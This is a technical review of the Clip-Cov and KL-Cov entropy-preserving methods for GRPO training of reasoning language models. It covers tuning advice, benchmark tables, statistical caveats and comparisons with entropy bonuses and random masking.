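Falling entropy is no reason to intervene while accuracy on held-out problems is still rising. If entropy falls and accuracy has stalled, the first check is whether the method is selecting tokens and, for KL-Cov, whether the ratios change. If the method is working as configured, the next step is to raise the share of tokens it selects or KL-Cov's penalty weight, both of which Cui and colleagues found to affect entropy. If entropy climbs while accuracy falls, the same settings should come down. Changing one setting at a time makes the result easier to interpret.

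A run should be stopped if responses are getting longer while the share of finished answers falls. Once nearly every response fails, there is almost no gradient left to repair the model, and a stronger covariance setting can't restore it. The practical fix is to resume from a checkpoint saved before these changes, with a lower learning rate or more problems per update. Checkpoints need to be frequent because a run can fail quickly. Joarder and colleagues evaluated every 20 steps, and two of their runs fell from usable to nearly zero accuracy between consecutive evaluations. Logging response length and the share of finished answers at every step adds almost no overhead.

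Many validation sets have too few questions for choosing between settings by accuracy. For an accuracy near 50%, Verma puts the margin of error at 4.4 points with 500 questions and 3.1 points with 1,000. This margin covers only the choice of questions, not the variation between training runs.

### Availability and adoption

A developer can use either method without writing the loss from scratch. verl's *Recipe* (2025) for the entropy mechanism includes KL-Cov scripts for Qwen2.5-7B on one machine and Qwen2.5-32B on several. SkyRL, another open-source training library, has examples of both methods. Its KL-Cov example selects 20% of tokens, which is 100 times the published share for the 7B model and 1,000 times that for the 32B model. At that level the penalty no longer targets outliers, because the top 20% of tokens averaged only 0.35 in the scores Cui and colleagues published. Joarder and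 colleagues built their version on TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library for language models.

Researchers often use Clip-Cov and KL-Cov as baselines for newer methods, as Liu and colleagues did. Some have also used Clip-Cov to train models for their own purposes, including Verma's search agent and the object-finding model in *Falcon Perception-HD*.

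## Accuracy and coverage in the original and later experiments

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO-MATH, the problem set that *DAPO* introduced. At each size, they compared plain GRPO, GRPO with clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Every batch had 256 prompts with eight responses each and was used for eight updates. Responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

The original experiments measured accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems. For the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and for AMC, an easier competition, accuracy was the mean over 32 sampled answers per problem (avg@32). For the other four sets, the model generated one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding).

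### The original results

All figures are percentages. The last row is the plain mean of the seven scores.

| Test set | 7B GRPO | 7B clip-higher | 7B Clip-Cov | 7B KL-Cov | 32B GRPO | 32B clip-higher | 32B Clip-Cov | 32B KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.2 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
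| AMC | 58.7 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| MATH500 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| OMNI-MATH | 27.9 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 39.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.7 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 49.0 |
| Minerva | 36.7 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Printed average | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
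| Plain mean | 39.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 50.6 | 51.6 |

By the paper's printed averages, KL-Cov beat GRPO by 2.0 points on the 7B model and 6.4 on the 32B model, and Clip-Cov beat GRPO by 1.8 and 4.5. But these averages are 0.3 to 1.3 points too high or too low for the scores they summarise. The recipe page in verl's documentation repeats them, and neither it nor the paper explains the discrepancy.

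Taking the plain mean of the individual scores leaves KL-Cov's lead over GRPO unchanged at both model sizes but raises Clip-Cov's lead to 2.7 and 5.5 points. It also moves Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov at 7B, by 41.7% to 41.1%, so the individual scores don't support preferring KL-Cov for the smaller model.

KL-Cov beat GRPO in all 14 comparisons, but Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on AMC at both model sizes, so the improvements on all benchmarks that Cui and colleagues describe hold only for KL-Cov. Clip-higher beat KL-Cov on OMNI-MATH, OlympiadBench and Minerva at 7B, and it beat Clip-Cov on AIME 2024 and AMC at 32B.

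The gains were much larger at 32B than at 7B. Cui and colleagues infer that the bigger model had more potential from pretraining, which entropy collapse had been holding back. Two model sizes are weak evidence for that, especially as KL-Cov penalised ten times as large a share of tokens at 7B as at 32B. A weak baseline may also have left more room for improvement at 32B. The GRPO run at that size scored 21.8% on AIME 2024. The initial GRPO run in *DAPO* reached 30% from a model of the same size, though with different training settings.

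### What 30 problems can settle

The two AIME sets account for about two thirds of KL-Cov's average gain at 32B. KL-Cov raised accuracy by 15.0 points on AIME 2024 and 14.6 on AIME 2025, compared with an average of 3.1 on the other five sets. Clip-Cov gained more on those five, averaging 4.2 points.

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single problem that goes from never solved to always solved adds 3.3 points. Sampling 32 answers per problem removes much of the random variation in the answers, but not the variation from which problems the competition included. If the whole gain over both years came from about nine of the 60 problems going from never to always solved, the standard error would be 4.6 points and the 95% margin about nine points either way. The average gain of 14.8 points would still be clearly above zero under this fairly pessimistic assumption.

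Smaller differences are less certain. KL-Cov's lead over clip-higher on AIME 2024 is 1.2 points, or about a third of a problem. Randomly sampling 32 answers per problem can give that difference a standard error of up to 2.2 points, even with the same 30 problems. Clip-higher alone gained 13.8 points over GRPO on this set, so most of the improvement there didn't require a covariance method. At 7B, KL-Cov's gains over GRPO equal less than half a problem on one AIME set and one problem on the other.

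These margins don't account for variation between training runs, which can be considerable in reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the table apparently comes from eight runs, one for each method and size. KL-Cov's consistent lead over GRPO makes chance a less likely explanation, but its 14 wins are weaker evidence than 14 independent ones would be, because all seven scores at a given size come from the same pair of models.

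### Gains late in training

Cui and colleagues argue that their methods let a model keep learning after GRPO has levelled off. At that point, KL-Cov's entropy was more than ten times GRPO's, but the absolute difference can still be modest because GRPO's entropy is so close to zero. Jin and colleagues measured 0.018 nats for GRPO and 0.197 nats for KL-Cov, which correspond to 1.02 and 1.22 effective options per token.

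In the published curves, responses grew steadily longer with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, and accuracy stayed above GRPO's. Clip-higher improved accuracy early on but then became unstable, and its accuracy levelled off and declined.

Cui and colleagues write in the caption to the curves that the methods avoid plateaus, but they don't report how much accuracy rose after GRPO stopped improving. A method could stay above GRPO by learning more at the start and then levelling off too. Cui and colleagues also don't state which training step the scores in the table come from. This matters most for clip-higher, because if its accuracy fell towards the end, it would look worse in a comparison of final checkpoints than in one of best checkpoints.

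Some of the gain may also come from longer responses, which use more computation per answer. The experiments don't compare the methods at equal response length.

Joarder and colleagues saw the predicted pattern on GSM8K, one of two test sets. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with rewards based on checked answers. On GSM8K, plain GRPO stopped improving at about step 40, while the run with KL-Cov kept improving until about step 140. On MATH500, the two runs had similar accuracy. Verma's *What Broke & Why* reports that a search agent trained with Clip-Cov did better in early evaluations, but its response length later collapsed.

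Some tasks may offer little to gain late in training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes other ways to keep entropy up, reports an AIME comparison in which all the algorithms scored very close to one another and reached their best results very early. The researchers also picked each algorithm's best checkpoint by its AIME score. This is a reasonable way to compare peak scores, but it can't show whether a method keeps a run improving for longer, because a run whose accuracy later collapses is still scored at its peak.

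### Six objectives at two sizes

Yu and colleagues compared Clip-Cov and KL-Cov with GRPO, DAPO, GTPO and EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages according to entropy. They trained low-rank adapters on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with one run per objective at each size. Their main aim was to find out what entropy measures, not to promote a new training method, although two of them had also worked on EP-GRPO.

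The averages below are of greedy accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and Minerva. Pass@64 is the share of MATH500 problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. Strategy retention measures how much variety remains among correct solutions.

| Objective | 3B average | 3B pass@64 | 3B strategy retention | 7B average | 7B pass@64 | 7B strategy retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
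| Untrained model | 23.05 | 92.8 | 100 | 19.53 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 24.43 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 31.69 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 24.38 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 33.44 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.75 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 28.56 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.35 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 35.72 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.78 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 30.97 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 24.03 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 31.37 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Clip-Cov had the best average at 3B but the lowest of the trained models at 7B, even though its 7B scores come from step 3,600, before that run failed. KL-Cov had the best average at 7B, but its 3B model was barely more accurate than the untrained one.

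Clip-Cov's lead at 3B and KL-Cov's lead at 7B both depend on a few problems, because the average gives a 30-problem AIME set the same weight as the 500-problem MATH500. At 3B, Clip-Cov leads GRPO by 3.3 points, and about 90% of that lead comes from a net five extra problems solved on AIME, AMC and Minerva. At 7B, KL-Cov has a higher average than DAPO because it solved seven more problems on those small sets, even though it solved 43 fewer on MATH500.

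The 7B ranking changes when every problem counts equally. Of 640 problems, DAPO solved 420, GRPO 392 and KL-Cov 384. At 3B, Clip-Cov still leads with 355, compared with 344 for DAPO and 342 for GRPO, but a lead of 11 problems in a single run is weak evidence of a better method. These counts assume that Minerva had 40 problems, because its scores change in steps of 2.5 points.

If the runs made only one update per batch, KL-Cov's penalty was inactive and its four-point lead over GRPO with the 7B model is due to chance.

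In the 3B runs, accuracy had little relation to entropy. Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and scored about four points lower. Yu and colleagues conclude that higher entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results.

Cui and colleagues could tune entropy through the settings of either method, but they similarly saw no relationship between the resulting entropy and accuracy in their own experiments. They leave open whether an optimal entropy level exists. Their results are compatible with the idea that avoiding entropy collapse improves accuracy but raising entropy further doesn't. Clip-Cov's result at 3B is harder to reconcile even with this explanation, though one run can't rule it out.

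### Later papers with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov as baselines

Most later tests come from papers that propose a competing method. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* introduces OPEFO, which rebalances the updates that raise and lower entropy. *MGE-PO* (2026) proposes an entropy-aware way of assigning credit within a response. Liu and colleagues propose HEAL, which is designed for training with few examples.

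The table gives mean accuracy in percent. The GRPO figure for Liu and colleagues comes from a run that used selected data but not HEAL's entropy reward.

| Source | Model | Design | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics sets, eight updates per batch | 45.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 52.4 |
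| *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* | Qwen3-4B-Base | Same | 44.8 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| *MGE-PO* | Qwen2.5-7B | Minerva and OlympiadBench, 64 answers per problem | 36.4 | 36.8 | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Medicine, physics and coding, probably one update per batch | 38.6 | – | 39.4 | 41.1 |

The proposed method scores highest every time, as one would expect in papers that introduce it. Researchers usually know their own method best and have more reason to tune it. The comparison between GRPO and the covariance methods is more informative because the researchers have less of a stake in it. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov beat GRPO in every row, by margins ranging from 0.4 to 5.5 points.

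For Qwen3-4B-Base, the OPEFO paper reports averages of 48.9 for Clip-Cov and 49.2 for KL-Cov, but the six scores average about 50.3 for both methods, as in the table above. Clip-Cov is therefore more than a point ahead of clip-higher, which averages 49.1, not slightly behind it as the reported averages imply.

A baseline in the same paper casts doubt on whether preserving entropy explains the gains. The GRPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov runs made eight updates per batch. The baseline, another GRPO run, made a single update on the whole batch, with a learning rate 2.83 times as high. The baseline's entropy also collapsed, but it averaged 50.1% on both models, within 0.6 points of Clip-Cov and KL-Cov on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and within 0.2 points on Qwen3-4B-Base. So changing the update schedule brought nearly the same improvement over ordinary GRPO without preserving entropy.

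This means that a gain over GRPO with eight updates can't by itself be credited to higher entropy, though the covariance methods may still work for a different reason than the single update. The comparison between the two GRPO runs is also imperfect, because they used different learning rates and the paper reports each method's checkpoint with the highest average on the test sets. Choosing the best checkpoint also hides any decline late in training, when the covariance methods should have their advantage.

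*MGE-PO* reports more mixed results for Qwen2.5-7B. KL-Cov beat GRPO by 0.8 to 3.5 points on all four test sets with accuracy figures. Clip-Cov, which has scores on only two of those sets, trailed GRPO by 0.3 points on Minerva and led it by 1.0 on OlympiadBench. KL-Cov trailed DAPO by 4.2 points on AMC but led it by 13.6 on Minerva.

The runs of Liu and colleagues may be more useful as a measure of noise. If they made only one update per batch, then clip-higher, KL-Cov and the GRPO run in the table were the same algorithm. Their scores still differed by up to 1.4 points in medicine, 1.1 in physics and 1.8 in coding. Noise will vary across models and test sets, but KL-Cov's original gain of 2.0 points at 7B is not much larger than these differences.

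Some papers also run a weaker or different version of the baseline:

- *PAEC* (2026) describes a penalty weight of 0.1 for KL-Cov as the original paper's recommendation, although it is only verl's default. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* uses the published weight of 1.
- *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) describes KL-Cov as a "coverage-aware" penalty on divergence from a reference model, with a cap on its size. The formula contains no covariance and selects no tokens. If the code follows it, the baseline isn't KL-Cov at all.
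- *Policy Split* (2026) takes Clip-Cov from the original authors' code, which avoids this kind of error.

A poor score for KL-Cov in a later paper may therefore reflect a weak or inactive penalty, or a different method. Judging such a comparison requires knowing the penalty weight, the share of selected tokens and the number of updates per batch.

### Coverage

Average accuracy can rise because a model gives correct answers more often on problems it could already solve. Pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, is a better test of whether the model can solve more problems. Cui and colleagues say that higher entropy lets the model explore more freely. Their results table contains no pass@k scores, but later papers report some.

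*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse* reports pass@k on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

| Attempts per problem | GRPO, eight updates | GRPO, one update | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 50.5 |
| 16 | 54.3 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
| 32 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 57.7 | 59.0 | 60.1 |
| 64 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 64.7 | 65.5 |

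With eight attempts, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov were five to six points ahead of GRPO, but with 64 they were level or slightly behind. On this set, the methods seem to have made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve more problems. GRPO with one update again did as well or better for most values of k, despite its collapsed entropy.

The AIME 2025 results look more favourable. Clip-Cov's pass@32 was 3.3 points above GRPO's and KL-Cov's was 2.5 points above, but each gain amounts to one problem or less. On AMC and MATH500, the gains were between 1.0 and 1.6 points. The pass@k figures also need some caution, because the paper's score for entropy regularisation on AIME 2024 falls from 46.9% at eight attempts to 43.9% at 16. The score can't fall if both figures come from the same set of answers, since more attempts can't make a solved problem unsolved.

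In *MGE-PO*, KL-Cov solved 38.9% of AIME 2024 and 57.8% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts, while GRPO solved 36.7% and 53.3%. The differences equal about two thirds of a problem on AIME 2024 and one and a third problems on AIME 2025.

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on MATH500, which has 500 problems, so each problem counts for 0.2 percentage points. Given 64 attempts per problem (pass@64), KL-Cov solved three more problems than GRPO at 3B and five more at 7B. Clip-Cov solved one more than GRPO at 3B. The untrained 7B model solved only 36.0% of the problems with greedy decoding but 94.8% with 64 attempts. None of the trained models exceeded 94.8%, so training had mostly helped the model solve on the first attempt problems it could already solve within 64.

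The effects on coverage appear small in all of these comparisons. KL-Cov may preserve slightly more coverage than GRPO, but the tests are too small and the runs too few to establish a consistent gain.

### Distinct correct solutions

Pass@k counts solved problems, so a model that can solve a problem in one way gets the same score as a model that can solve it in three. Token entropy doesn't distinguish them either, because rewording the same proof also raises it. Yu and colleagues therefore measured the variety of solution strategies directly.

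The researchers sampled responses to 200 fixed problems before training and at four points during it. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid. They grouped the responses with a correct answer and valid reasoning by core strategy, and people audited both the model's judgements and the grouping. For each problem, the effective number of strategies is the exponential of the entropy of the responses' distribution across these groups. Retention is that number after training divided by the number before.

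Suppose a model uses three strategies equally often, which gives an effective number of 3. After training, it uses one of them 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The entropy is then 0.64 nats, the effective number is 1.9, and retention is 63%. The model still uses all three strategies, but it is much less likely to try two of them.

Actual losses were far smaller. Every objective reduced the variety, but the 3B models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of it, and the 7B models between 85.9% and 96.2%. Clip-Cov retained 1.8 percentage points more than GRPO at 3B and 3.9 more at 7B, again measured before its failure. KL-Cov retained 0.6 points more than GRPO at 3B and 2.7 more at 7B. EP-GRPO retained the most at both sizes but had the lowest average accuracy of the six objectives at 3B.

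Objectives that retained more strategies tended to have higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across the six objectives at 3B and 1.0 across the five with usable results at 7B. Yu and colleagues call this association exploratory, which seems right given so few data points. At 3B, four of the six objectives were within three MATH500 problems of one another.

The retention figures are the most direct evidence that limiting updates on high-covariance tokens preserves useful variety, not just uncertainty about wording. But they come from one run per objective, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether the choice of tokens was responsible. Dropping the same number of tokens at random might have had a similar effect. Jin and colleagues tested this possibility for entropy and accuracy.

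## Comparison with global entropy bonuses and random masking

Two simpler alternatives to Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are rewarding entropy on every token and dropping the gradient of randomly chosen tokens. Cui and colleagues tested only the simplest form of entropy bonus, and it did poorly. Jin and colleagues later compared both alternatives with the covariance methods on one model and found little difference in average accuracy, although Clip-Cov had the highest average pass@64.

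### How an entropy bonus works

An entropy bonus adds the policy entropy H to the training objective, multiplied by a coefficient c:

objective = GRPO objective + c · H

Entropy bonuses are much older than reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes them as a common way to keep a policy from becoming deterministic too early.

At each position, the bonus pushes the logit of token a by

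−c · π(a) (ln π(a) + h)

where h is the entropy at that position. Tokens with probability above exp(−h) are pushed down and all others are pushed up. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the pushes are −0.31c, +0.16c and +0.15c. The formula contains no advantage, so the bonus flattens the distribution in the same way in correct and incorrect responses, and at a decisive step as much as in the middle of a word.

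The entropy bonus has a tiny effect at any one position. With c = 0.005, it lowers the logit of the token with probability 0.7 by 0.0016 times the learning rate, while sampling that token in a response with advantage +1 raises the logit by 0.3 times the learning rate. But GRPO's updates raise the logit for some responses and lower it for others, so they largely cancel, whereas the bonus moves it in the same direction every time.

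Clip-Cov and KL-Cov only limit updates, so they don't favor flat distributions as an entropy bonus does. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct, the two methods have little to limit, but the bonus still flattens the distribution on that prompt unless the training code filters the prompt out.

An entropy bonus also needs more memory than the covariance score. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* points out that computing the entropy exactly requires the logits of the whole vocabulary. For 8,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is 1.2 billion logits, or 2.4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

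*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes how an entropy term changes the optimal policy. With the term, the policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value / c), where c is the term's coefficient, rather than always picking the most valuable action.

This makes the result very sensitive to c when there are many possible tokens. Suppose one of 150,000 tokens is right and each of the others has an advantage 0.1 lower. With c = 0.005, the right token has a probability of 99.97%. With c = 0.01, its probability is only 13%, because the wrong tokens together outweigh it even though each is very unlikely. Doubling the coefficient can therefore turn coherent text into noise, although these figures are only illustrative because real advantages change as the policy changes.

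### The original experiments

Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for the entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than in the other baseline runs.

The right coefficient also seems to depend on the setup. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with fixed bonuses, a coefficient of 0.001 eased the collapse, but with 0.002, entropy kept rising late in training. Both values are well below the 0.005 that gave Cui and colleagues a stable run. Verma found no constant bonus that worked for the search agent.

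A fixed coefficient is hard to choose partly because the entropy bonus's gradient shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. At a position with two possible tokens, the gradient is 29 times smaller when their probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001 than when they are 0.9 and 0.1, so a small bonus may be unable to reverse a collapse. The bonus can also become too strong later in training, when the model answers more prompts correctly in every sample, because those prompts no longer contribute a GRPO gradient to counteract it.

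In experiments by Jin and colleagues, fixed bonuses made responses more varied, as measured by the share of word sequences that were unique. The bonuses also reduced overconfidence. Before training, the model gave correct responses clearly higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. A positive coefficient lessened this effect, while a negative one, which rewards low entropy, made it worse.

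Cui and colleagues also tested applying a KL penalty towards the original model throughout training. It kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy, which is unsurprising because the penalty pulls the policy back towards a model that solves far fewer problems.

### A bonus with a target

An adaptive bonus replaces the fixed coefficient with one that responds to entropy. Jin and colleagues used a version from the developers of the Skywork Open Reasoner 1 models. It has a target entropy δ and a stored coefficient c, which changes by a fixed amount Δ after each step:

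- If entropy is below δ, the bonus applies with coefficient c, and c then rises by Δ.
- If entropy is at or above δ, no bonus applies, and c falls by Δ.

Suppose Δ is 0.001 and the coefficient c starts at zero. If entropy stays below the target, c reaches 0.005 after five steps and keeps rising until entropy recovers. The bonus switches off as soon as entropy passes the target. A developer can therefore choose an entropy level without guessing which coefficient will produce it.

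The original comparison included no adaptive bonus, so it was a fair test of fixed bonuses but not of bonuses in general. The omission is understandable, because the Skywork report came out in the same month as the paper by Cui and colleagues, who cite it on how sensitive bonuses are to their coefficient. The sweep was also coarse, with only one of its four values in the useful range, while KL-Cov had different settings for the two model sizes. The benchmark table for the covariance methods contains no bonus runs.

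### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Jin and colleagues made the missing comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems, with 256 prompts per batch, 16 responses per prompt and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The runs comparing entropy methods used four updates per batch. The adaptive bonus had a target entropy of either 0.2 nats or 0.366 nats, the model's entropy before training.

The random control dropped the gradient of randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages, using the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov.

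The table gives results in percent for the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, MATH500, AMC 2023 and Minerva, with 64 sampled answers per problem. The first two accuracy columns are the published averages, which weight each test set equally. The last two weight every problem equally and are calculated from the scores for each test set, assuming 40 problems in AMC and 272 in Minerva. The increments in the scores are consistent with those counts.

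| Method | Entropy (nats) | Avg@64 | Pass@64 | Avg@64 over all problems | Solved within 64 attempts, of 872 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.366 | 20.40 | 68.35 | 31.4 | 707 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 | 56.1 | 677 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 43.96 | 73.80 | 55.8 | 718 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.05 | 72.12 | 53.1 | 690 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.35 | 73.75 | 57.2 | 706 |
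| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 44.96 | 75.83 | 57.5 | 725 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.54 | 74.43 | 54.0 | 709 |
| Random masking | 0.058 | 44.88 | 73.13 | 56.8 | 708 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.12 | 74.39 | 60.1 | 732 |

In the published averages, Clip-Cov was no more accurate than GRPO, and KL-Cov was 1.5 points worse. Clip-Cov beat GRPO by 0.6 to 3.3 points on four of the five test sets, but GRPO's 7.3-point lead on AMC's 40 problems offset these gains in the average. If every problem is weighted equally, Clip-Cov is 1.4 points ahead of GRPO and KL-Cov is 2.1 points behind it.

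Other runs in the same paper indicate how much of this could be noise. Jin and colleagues trained nine models with one update per batch on between 1,246 and about 17,000 problems. Their average accuracies ranged from 43.1% to 44.3%, and the number of problems they solved within 64 attempts ranged from 719 to 732. The differences in average accuracy between Clip-Cov, GRPO, random masking and the better adaptive bonus are well below this 1.2-point spread, and runs with four updates per batch may vary more.

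The evidence for Clip-Cov is much stronger on coverage than in the other comparisons, where the differences were only a few problems. Within 64 attempts, Clip-Cov solved 48 more problems than GRPO with four updates, including 25 more from MATH500 and 19 more from Minerva. It solved 18 more than the untrained model, while GRPO solved 30 fewer.

However, GRPO with only one update per batch worked at least as well. It solved 732 problems and had the highest accuracy in the table when every problem counts equally. Its entropy also fell, but less than with four updates. Clip-Cov may therefore mainly repair damage from reusing each batch, which a developer could avoid by making fewer updates per batch.

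Two features of the evaluation affect the comparison. Jin and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its score on AIME 2025, one of the five benchmarks in the average. Without that benchmark, GRPO averages 52.5% and Clip-Cov 51.7%. They also sampled all answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a higher-entropy policy samples more unlikely tokens, some of which will be mistakes. Cui and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for AIME and AMC and greedy decoding on the other benchmarks, so uncertainty about individual tokens would have hurt their models less.

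### Code and instruction following

The sampling temperature may also help explain the results outside mathematics. The models had trained only on mathematics, but Jin and colleagues also tested them on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and IF-Eval, which checks whether responses follow instructions, such as using a required format.

| Method | LiveCodeBench avg@64 | LiveCodeBench pass@64 | IF-Eval avg@64 | IF-Eval pass@64 |
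|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.6 | 30.2 | 22.7 | 80.5 |
| GRPO | 12.4 | 34.6 | 29.8 | 70.4 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 7.2 | 33.1 | 31.3 | 68.9 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 6.3 | 32.4 | 29.7 | 69.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 7.9 | 34.6 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| KL-Cov | 7.6 | 34.9 | 30.8 | 68.4 |
| Random masking | 8.8 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 69.5 |

GRPO was the most accurate of these methods on code, at 12.4% compared with 7.9% for Clip-Cov. Clip-Cov's model could solve as many problems within 64 attempts, but it was less reliable on each attempt. One wrong token can break a program, so random sampling errors are especially harmful in code. Sampling at a lower temperature would show whether these errors explain the gap.

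On IF-Eval, every method in the table, including the entropy methods, raised average accuracy but reduced pass@64 by 10 to 12 points.

### What the random control shows

Jin and colleagues conclude from the random control that adjusting the weight of tokens with positive advantages effectively controls entropy while preserving performance. Random masking came within 0.1 points of Clip-Cov's average accuracy, so choosing tokens by covariance did not improve accuracy in this experiment. But plain GRPO also matched Clip-Cov, so there was no accuracy improvement for the random control to help explain.

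The choice of tokens probably affected entropy. Random masking and Clip-Cov dropped the same share of tokens, but entropy ended at 0.058 nats with random masking and 0.209 with Clip-Cov. This fits the theory, because a random token usually has a covariance score close to zero.

It is less clear why random masking left entropy above GRPO's 0.018 nats. If Clip-Cov used its published share of 0.02%, and about half of all tokens had positive advantages, the control dropped only one in 2,500 of the positive ones, which should have almost no effect on entropy. The gap is small in absolute terms, at about 0.04 effective options per token, and could be due to chance or to some other difference between the two loss functions.

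The same doubt applies to coverage. Random masking solved 31 more problems than GRPO within 64 attempts, about two thirds of Clip-Cov's gain. If the masking had almost no effect, the GRPO run may have scored low by chance. Clip-Cov's lead over random masking is 17 problems, only slightly more than the spread among the nine similar runs.

The control also drops tokens only from successful responses, whereas the high-covariance tokens that Clip-Cov targets are mostly unlikely tokens in failed ones. A closer control would drop random unlikely tokens from failed responses, to test whether the exact score matters or whether dropping any such token is enough.

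The adaptive bonus with a target of 0.2, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov all finished with an entropy of about 0.2 nats. Clip-Cov's average accuracy was 1.9 points higher than the bonus's, and it solved 35 more problems within 64 attempts. KL-Cov's leads over the bonus were 0.5 points and 19 problems. These differences at similar entropy are the experiment's best evidence that limiting selected updates preserves more useful variety than rewarding entropy everywhere. But with its target raised to 0.366, the bonus had a higher average accuracy than either covariance method, and Jin and colleagues report only one setting for each covariance method.

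### Changing the weight of successful responses

Jin and colleagues' own method, positive-advantage reweighting, multiplies the loss of every token with a positive advantage by a weight λ between 0 and 1. They reason that successful responses drive entropy collapse while failed ones counteract it, as Hao and colleagues also found.

They tried three schedules for λ. The first trains only on tokens with non-positive advantages for half the run, then raises λ steadily from 0 to 1. The second raises λ with each pass over the data. The third starts λ at 0 and, after every step, raises it by 0.05 if entropy is above 0.2 nats or lowers it by 0.05 if entropy is below that.

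To test the idea behind the method, separate models were also trained without negative advantages and without positive ones. Some of the experiments were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives averages for the five mathematics sets.

| Training | Qwen entropy | Qwen avg@64 / pass@64 | Llama entropy | Llama avg@64 / pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates | 0.018 | 44.99 / 71.26 | 0.038 | 21.35 / 57.39 |
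| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.30 / 67.65 | 0.028 | 20.98 / 58.76 |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.70 / 73.49 | 2.180 | 17.10 / 56.98 |
| Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.66 / 73.19 | 0.195 | 21.63 / 57.07 |
| GRPO, one update | 0.118 | 44.12 / 74.39 | 0.136 | 26.03 / 53.67 |

With reweighting, entropy ended close to the target on both models, but the evidence that reweighting improves accuracy is weak. Its gains over GRPO were 0.7 points on Qwen and 0.3 on Llama, which could be due to chance. The other two schedules, which Jin and colleagues ran only on Qwen, averaged 44.9% and 45.1%. The schedule that began without positive advantages also did worse than GRPO outside mathematics, with a pass@64 of 60.9% on IF-Eval compared with GRPO's 70.4%.

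On Llama, GRPO with one update per batch was 4.4 points more accurate than reweighting, although its pass@64 was lower. Training without negative advantages gave the highest pass@64 and the lowest entropy, so the link between entropy and coverage doesn't hold for every model. The Llama experiments didn't include Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, an entropy bonus or random masking, so those methods were compared directly on only one model.

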